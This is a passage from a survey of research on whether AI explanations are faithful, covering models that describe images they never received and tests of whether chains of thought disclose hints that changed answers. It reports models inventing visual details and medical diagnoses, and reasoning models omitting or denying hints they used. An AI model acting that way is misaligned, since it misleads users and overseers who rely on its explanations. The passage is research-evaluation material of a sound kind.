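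The results for audio are particularly hard to interpret. On Video-MMMU, the checker judged 72.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's citations to the picture relevant, but only 41.5% of its citations to the audio. Gemini 3 Pro may be worse at locating speech than visual evidence, or the checker may be worse at recognising speech. Separate human labels for picture and audio would help explain the gap.

The Qwen3-VL models process only the picture, yet up to 31.6% of their citations were to the soundtrack. On WorldSense, the checker accepted 58.5% of the audio citations from Qwen3-VL-Instruct, compared with 53.1% of those from Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, which does receive the sound. The checker may have made the same guesses from context as the model, or the guesses may have been right, since a person at a microphone is usually making a sound. If the guesses were right, the claims are grounded, but they cite a source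 the model did not use.

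## Explanations of images that were never supplied

When a model describes a photograph it was never given, every visual detail is fabricated. A judge model can establish this from the text alone, with no risk of misreading the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models without supplying images. They call an answer a mirage if it describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing.

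### Questions with the image removed

Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and number plates. Each question asks about an image, but the researchers sent only the text and gave no warning that anything was missing. GPT-5 then decided whether each answer mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty:

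mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention the missing image or show uncertainty

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

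The formula counts every answer that GPT-5 did not flag, so an answer from general knowledge that describes no image would also count as a mirage. To reduce this risk, the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions, but this wording also implies that there is an image.

Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on the mirage rate. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than when software called them directly, but this difference disappeared when the researchers added a line saying that one file was attached. The mirage rate therefore partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise, as Perez's planted errors did for text.

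### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image: a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total, including melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could recommend urgent care for a condition it had made up.

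*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model given no image assumes the most likely one for the question, and that images enter training data because they show something noteworthy. The prompt may also have contributed, since it said an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". The experiment covered only one model, so the size of the bias in others is unknown.

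### What the mirage score measures

A model can invent an image and still answer correctly. To measure how often this happens on existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define a second quantity:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MMMU-Pro has 1,730 multiple-choice questions about images from 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of them correctly with the images and 47.9% (829 questions) without them. Its mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, or 63%. Across six benchmarks, the four models tested had average mirage scores of 70% to 80%.

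The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concludes that the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance. This doesn't follow, because a model may use the image even for a question it could have answered from the text. The mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, also includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, random guessing is right half the time. A hypothetical model that was 70% accurate with images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 50 / 70, or 71%.

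Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, separate the two effects in their study of questions about traffic videos:

blind gap = accuracy without the video − accuracy from guessing

visual gain = accuracy with the video − accuracy without it

The same formulas work for images. Guessing on MMMU-Pro gives 25% with four options per question, so GPT-5.1 has a blind gap of 22.9 points and a visual gain of 28.1 points. The images added more to its accuracy than the clues in the text did.

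Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Their own results for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points.

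### Telling the model to guess

In the standard mirage test, nobody tells the model that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues compared this with a second prompt, which said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. With the second prompt, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

The researchers suggest that a model that assumes there is an image picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knows it is guessing. They did not test this explanation directly, and they compared the prompts on only one model. The word "guess" might instead lead the model to reason less carefully. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image will miss some of those questions.

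### X-ray explanations from a text-only model

To test how well a model can do using hidden patterns alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

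The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, while the radiologists had to read the X-rays. The result shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be inferred from the questions alone. It doesn't show that a text model can diagnose patients.

The small model also wrote explanations that described findings on the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues report that some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, although their methods section describes no blind test with readers. Some of the descriptions may be accurate. If a question's wording suggests fluid around the lungs and the X-ray does show it, the model's claim is grounded by luck. But the model never received the X-ray, so an explanation that credits the image for the answer is unfaithful.

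Someone who only reads such an explanation cannot tell that the model was never given the image. A radiologist with the X-ray could check each finding, but even a perfect match would not show that the model had used the image. This is an example of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading.

### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy for benchmarks called B-Clean:

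1. Run every model to be compared on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Test the models with images on the questions that are left.

They applied it to three models without the optional step.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
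|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Questions after cleaning | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| Accuracy of GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but after cleaning they were only one or two points apart on about 500 questions, which is too small a gap to tell which is better. Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

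The rule removes questions that models answer correctly by luck, along with questions that give away their answers. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore discard more than half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues.

Korkut and colleagues make a related criticism, that B-Clean also removes questions for which the video is useful. They tested it on two sets of questions about traffic accidents and report visual gains of −19.9 and −10.7 points on the remaining questions, which would mean that the video made the model less accurate. These figures conflict with others in the same table. On the first set, the model's accuracy was 23.5% with the video and about 15.0% without it, calculated from its blind gap, so the visual gain should be +8.6. The same calculation gives +30.6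 for the second set. If the accuracies and blind gaps are right, B-Clean did slightly better on this measure than the filter Korkut and colleagues propose instead, which had gains of 7.4 and 25.5.

Cleaning also protects a benchmark only against the models used to clean it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% when shown just the answer options. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. Asadi and colleagues likewise warn that B-Clean's scores are relative and don't apply to models outside the comparison.

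### Whether models ignore real images

A model that describes images it was never given may still use the images it does receive, because the two tests give it different inputs. Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim that models never use images.

Results on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro are good evidence that models do use images when they are supplied. None of the three models had answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly without the images, but with them they got between 67% and 73% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

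Ahmed and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, questions with either blank images or real images that belonged to other questions. It produced mirages for 73.9% of the blank images. The rate was 37.5% for wrong images from the same field, such as a different chest X-ray, and 23.7% for wrong images from another field. A model whose answers did not depend on the image would have had about the same rate in all three cases.

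Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to list a film's genres from only its poster or only its plot summary, and to predict what they would answer if they had both. In the median case, supplying the missing poster or summary changed the list for 70.1% of films. The models predicted far fewer changes, and their median predicted rate never exceeded 9.6% on any task in the study.

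Some models ignore the images they are given. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that LLaVA-Med-7B answers "yes" whichever X-ray it receives. In the same study, a text-only model outscored two models that were given images overall, but every model that used the images beat it on questions that required an image.

Editing the relevant part of an image is a better test of whether a model uses the image than removing it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of an ordinary picture and an edited copy, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures. For 131 of those, it gave the same count for the edited copy, which was wrong.

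Zhou and colleagues also object that an answer may stay the same by chance when the image is removed, especially if there are few options. They instead blur the image in seven steps and count only answers that never change. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, about half the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of these were right. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the image, since a mildly blurred picture may still show enough to answer the question. But at the strongest setting, the outlines of objects are no longer recognisable.

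A model's confidence is little help in spotting a mirage. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models answering yes-or-no medical questions averaged about 0.79 confidence when given no image or a black one, and 0.90 when given a random medical image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show whether a model relied on a real image, and looks for signs in the model's internal activity instead.

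### Models released since

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, repeated the test on 28 models, many newer than those in the Mirage study. They used 1,116 questions about laboratory results such as spectra and microscope images. In 9.2% of cases with the images removed, the models said the image was missing and withheld an answer.

| Model | Withheld an answer because the image was missing | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without |
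|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

OpenAI's models seem to have improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol withheld an answer in only 15.0% of cases. But withholding 9.2% of answers does not imply a mirage rate of 90.8%, because the prompt told the models to give an answer, and a guess with a warning about the missing image counted as an ordinary answer. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy with images is also misleadingly low, because it refused 500 questions and Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong.

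Every model was less accurate without the images, by 14.5 points on average. The models still answered 59% as many questions correctly as they had with the images, even though the researchers had tried to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone.

Whether a model refuses to answer when images are missing can depend on the type of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about several views of the same scene. Without the images, Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting objects. Three other open models never refused.

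### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer *A* from a question *Q* and an image *V*. The best possible model that uses the image still has an average error of *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer once the question and image are known. For the best model that ignores the image, the error is *H*(*A* | *Q*). The difference is the information that the image adds:

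*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always shows which answer is correct. Using the image then reduces the error by only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common, so training does little to make the model use it. The training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing penalises a model for responding to one as if it were the right image.

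The TIDE method trains a model in two stages. The first trains the model's image component to match each question with its own image rather than wrong ones. In the second, every training question appears four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and decline in the other three cases.

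The researchers tested ten openly available models in 15 training runs, using 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. A judge model received a caption of the image actually shown, so it could tell whether an answer described that image or an imaginary one. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. Afterwards, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. These are the averages for four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

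| Image shown | What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The trained model still accepts about a quarter of the wrong images from the same field. In a hospital, such images would be scans filed under the wrong patient, which are also the hardest for people to notice.

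The drawback is that the model also refuses some valid images, at a rate that varies widely between runs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Making a trained model less likely to decline can recover some valid answers, but it also lets more mirages through.

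Most of the improvement seems to come from the second stage. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a separate set of tests, the second stage alone lowered the rate from 44.7% to 6.1%. Training on valid images alone raised it to 96.4%, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77.3%. The model apparently needs training on blank and wrong images to learn to decline them.

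An easier option is to leave the model unchanged and block suspicious answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to measure how well the image fits the question. Across 14 models, mirage rates started between 57.3% and 75.0%, and the detector reduced the rate to 7.5%. Ahmed and colleagues found that the best detectors matched TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but TIDE kept more correct answers on valid images (45.4%, against 38.4% and 40.2% for two detectors).

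Ahmed and colleagues compared their judge with human labels for 420 answers. The judge detected 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages, so the true rates are probably lower than the reported ones, both before and after training. Mirages also fell from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, a benchmark the models had not trained on, with almost no change in accuracy.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline did not make it better at reading valid images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what a picture shows, it scored 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

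## Tests that edit the text input or the explanation

Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question about a medical report, with a note above the report that a professor believes the answer is C. The model answers C and supports it with three accurate quotations from the report. A groundedness check would pass every claim. But if the model would have answered B without the note, its explanation leaves out the reason it chose C.

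An experimenter can find this out by removing the note and asking the model again. Text suits such interventions because an experimenter can easily delete one sentence, insert one word or rewrite one step of an explanation without changing the rest.

### Deleting the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for explanations that highlight passages of the input. Both compare the probability that the model gives its answer before and after a deletion:

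comprehensiveness = *P*(answer, full text) − *P*(answer, text without the highlighted passages)

sufficiency = *P*(answer, full text) − *P*(answer, highlighted passages alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its answer when the highlighted passages are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those passages are kept. If the passages produced the answer, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be close to zero.

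Imagine that a model reads a written description of the kettle clip and gives the answer "the water had boiled" a probability of 0.90. The other probabilities here are also invented:

| Highlighted sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle whistles | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| The curtains are yellow | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

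Both sentences are grounded, but only the whistle seems to have influenced the answer.

Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the model ignored a sentence. If the description also mentioned steam pouring from the spout, the probability might stay at 0.88 without the whistle, because the steam leads to the same answer. The whistle would then score 0.02 even if the model had used it.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to methods that score how much each word mattered to a model. One of these methods, LIME, estimates importance by altering the input and observing how the output changes. On film reviews, attention weights matched the words that people had highlighted more closely than LIME did. But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention's top words and 0.06 for random words. Attention therefore gave more plausible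 but less faithful highlights on this test, although LIME has an advantage because, like the test, it works by altering the input.

Free-text explanations are harder to test this way because they don't mark which words they are based on. If an explanation cites its evidence, an experimenter can delete the cited sentence or mask the cited part of a video.

### Inserting a cause

Deletion can only test evidence already in the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues instead inserted words until a model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words.

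In one task, a model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it, or did neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly changed its answer to "contradiction". Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

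The researchers used a trained editing model to try up to four insertions at each of four positions, then repeated the search with random adjectives and adverbs. Across three datasets and four types of model, they found an insertion that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation for 31% to 59% of inputs. In the worst case, an insertion changed the answer for 67% of inputs, and the explanation left out the inserted words for 88% of those.

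A longer search would probably find more, so these percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. The models were small and trained for these tasks, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers also built new inputs from the reasons given in explanations and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. One model had answered "neither" because, it said, people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it instead answered that the second sentence follows from the first. The test flagged 23% to 40% of explanations as unfaithful on a dataset of nonsensical statements, and 8% to 10% on the sentence pairs,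 where the researchers could build a new input less than half the time.

### Whether models disclose hints

A hint about the answer is a simpler cause to insert. Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought this way in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned the hints.

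Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to extend the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Even when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

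Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of these switches in which the chain acknowledges the hint. Young judged the chains in two ways:

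| Source of the hint | Switches | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by keywords and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

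The keyword method accepted any chain with a telltale phrase, and three judge models assessed the rest. In the other method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. A chain that mentions the professor and then claims to confirm the answer independently could pass the keyword method and fail Claude's assessment. The choice of method also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest disclosure rate of the 12 models by the keyword method (98.9%), but the seventh highest by Claude's judgement (68.3%).

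Claude judged that the models disclosed the hints 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently disclose more. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. This doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and one told the model to use the information, which makes a mention more likely.

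Some switches may also have happened by chance. Young's sixth kind of hint moved the target answer to the top of the list, and only 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If chance produced that many switches, it could account for up to 29% of the 650 switches after a reminder of an earlier answer. A chain can't disclose a hint that had no effect, so the true disclosure rate for the reminder may be higher than 35.5%.

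However, every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and models may be less likely to disclose helpful hints. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so users who see only the final answer learn less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers also leave out most other details of the reasoning, so the gap alone doesn't show suppression.

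### Editing the chain of thought

Hint tests examine what a chain of thought leaves out. An experimenter can also test whether the model uses what the chain contains by editing the chain and asking for the answer again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four such edits, which researchers have since applied to audio models too.

Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. It writes that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that 35 minutes after that is 16:15.

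| Edit | Example | Evidence against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain after the first step | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Write "1 hour 25 minutes" and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with "..." | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the steps but keep their meaning | The answer changes |

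The first three edits remove or spoil the reasoning, so a model that relied on it should change its answer. Paraphrasing changes only the wording, so if the answer changes, the model may have relied on something in the original wording that readers wouldn't notice.

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts early answering to single explanations. The experimenter cuts the chain after each step in turn. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of three steps, the test counts the other two as unfaithful.

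Lanham and colleagues found that models' reliance on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks and had little relation to how much the chain improved accuracy. Models relied on it most on AQuA and LogiQA, two reasoning benchmarks, possibly because they could not solve those problems without writing out the steps.

However, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. A model that can do the sum without writing anything may still go through the same steps internally. The chain would then describe its reasoning correctly, even though the answer doesn't depend on the text. A model may also notice an added mistake and correct it, which requires reading the chain carefully.

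A changed answer can also mislead, because the edit may have confused the model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) sets a stricter condition for structured reasoning steps from which a program can calculate the answer. The model's original answer must match its original steps, and its new answer must match the edited steps. In the train example, the model would have to answer 16:15 before the edit and 16:05 after it. A match before the edit isn't enough, because the model may have reached 16:15 by a shortcut that happens to agree with its steps.

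### When a chain leaves out the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text can't record everything that influenced an answer, but what it does record may be accurate.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains left out the hint. They then replaced those chains with an ellipsis, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. Another test involved training the model to forget individual reasoning steps. By that measure, at least half the chains that could be tested for Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that mattered. Many of the chains that failed the hint test therefore had some influence on the answer.

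A chain of thought can influence the answer and still mislead its readers. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. They found that part of the effect passes through chains that never mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways this could happen, including that the hint leads to an obviously illogical step or that it slightly biases many steps that each look reasonable. To locate the effect, an experimenter can have the model rewrite the rest of the chain from different points and see where the answers shift.

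In the second case, the steps did help produce the answer, but a reader would not learn that the model would have written different steps without the hint. Whether this omission makes the explanation unfaithful depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking whether a professor's opinion swayed a diagnosis needs the information that was left out. A false denial is worse than an omission, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints while using them.

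Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a chain omits the hint only because it is incomplete, the hint should appear in some of the model's other attempts. They sampled 128 chains per question and kept those that led to the hinted answer. If *c* of these *n* chains mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains does so is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

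where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two chains out of ten mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 0.67.

With a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B's faithful@16 was almost 0.9, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or visual markers, raising *k* hardly increased the score. The score rises with *k* for any model that ever mentions the hint, so a model that rarely mentions it can still score high at *k* = 16. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, faithful@16 would be about 0.9. A user normally reads one chain, so faithful@1 is more relevant.

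### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation reflects how a model works, it should help a reader predict what the model will do with a new input. Researchers call this property simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested it with GPT-5-mini as the reader. They gave it a Wikipedia passage, a question, another model's answer, and a second question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted how the other model would answer the second question, once without and once with that model's explanation of its first answer:

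simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

These are the gains in percentage points over 1,204 pairs of questions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Short explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

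Hong and Roth identified the influential sentences and words by altering the passage and observing how the model's output changed. A plain template naming the influential sentence helped far more than a fluent rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, which gained only about two points.

The large gains for chains of thought don't mean that they are the most faithful. Llama's chains also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting the other two models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which helps predict any model's answers.

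One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how this can happen. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which practically answered the second question. With it, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

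Simulatability is therefore closer to usefulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. A simulatability score would be better evidence of faithfulness if it counted only the gain in prediction accuracy that disappears when the explanation comes from a different model.

### Explanations tied to a program's verdict

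In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to strengthen the link between explanation and answer through training. Each of their texts contains a problem, an explanation and a short claim, for example about whether a mathematical proof is valid. A program called a verifier supplies the correct verdict, for instance by running the proof through a proof checker.

The researchers add a simple classifier that averages the model's activations over the explanation and predicts the verdict from them. Training minimises the sum

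*L* = *L*(text) + λ₁ *L*(claim) + λ₂ *L*(consistency)

The first term penalises errors in predicting the next word, the second penalises wrong claims, and the third penalises the classifier's mistakes. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The consistency term pushes the model to store the verdict in its activations while it processes the explanation.

They then test the link with increasingly demanding questions:

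1. Decodability: can the classifier read the verdict from the activations?
2. Counterfactual following: if the researchers swap in text that belongs to a different verdict, does the prediction change to match?
3. Causal influence: if they copy activations from one explanation into another, does the claim that the model writes change?
4. Generation: does the explanation that the model writes describe the right thing?

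| Setting | What the verifier decides | Measure | With consistency term | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzles | Which of eight hidden states applies | Claim follows copied activations | 73–89% | 31% |
| LeanCheck | Whether a proof is valid | Classifier accuracy | 100% | 51% |
| KataGo | Chance of winning a game of Go, in ten bands | Classifier accuracy | 81.1% | 25.1% |
| Code | Twelve properties of a short program | Classifier accuracy | 98.6% | 28.6% |
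| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim | Classifier follows swapped evidence | 39% | 34% |

The puzzle experiment provides the best evidence of causal influence. The researchers ran the model on one puzzle, saved its activations for the explanation, and copied them into a run on a second puzzle. In models trained with the consistency term, the claim usually changed to match the first puzzle. Copying after the last layer had no effect, as expected, because no later computation could use the copied activations. The test used a tiny two-layer model and 64 pairs of puzzles per version.

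The classifier accuracies are harder to interpret. In the Go setting, the version without the consistency term never trained the classifier, so its 25.1% is the score of an untrained classifier and doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. The same seems true of the proofs and the code.

For the proofs, the researchers also paired valid proofs with explanations of why they fail, and invalid proofs with explanations of why they hold. A classifier that read only the explanation agreed with the explanation every time and with the proof 1% of the time. A classifier that read only the proof did the opposite. This shows that each classifier uses the text it reads, but the explanations came from small sets of stock phrases, which are easy to learn. The classifier that read the explanation was always right, but its model wrote the correct verdict in only 64% of cases. In the Go setting,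 the classifiers followed swapped commentary 52% to 55% of the time and stayed with the original verdict about 14% of the time.

The paper takes its title from the code setting. Given a program for selection sort, the model correctly labelled its running time as O(*n*²), meaning that the time grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", and it gave the time there as O(*n*). It explained a Caesar cipher as a search for palindromes. About 18% of the reviewed explanations gave the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A pretrained model did no better than one trained from scratch.

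This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model learned to write mismatched explanations from training data in which the researchers had deliberately paired code with explanations of other programs. The consistency term did nothing to correct this, even with 10,000 times the weight, which is a more informative finding. The classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data, so there were no errors left for the model to learn from.

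Ananthula and Kumarappan also use "unfaithful" only to mean that the explanation and the claim describe different algorithms. They did not test what produced the claim. The explanation of selection sort is certainly ungrounded, since the code doesn't sum a list. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the model when a verifier confirms what it writes, which would act on the text directly.

For FEVER, they report that a classifier with access to the claim reached 99% accuracy, compared with 44% for one that read only the evidence, and conclude that the first relied on the claim's wording. Their other results contradict this. When they changed the evidence but kept the claim, the first classifier's output changed to match 97% of the time, which it couldn't do from the claim alone. The second classifier was at a disadvantage because a model that reads from left to right processes the evidence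 before it reaches the claim the evidence is supposed to support.

### Comparing the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note that the reasoning that led to a model's answer is usually unknown. Most of the tests above only compare a model's outputs with one another, so they may measure consistency instead of faithfulness. A model could learn to mention every hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

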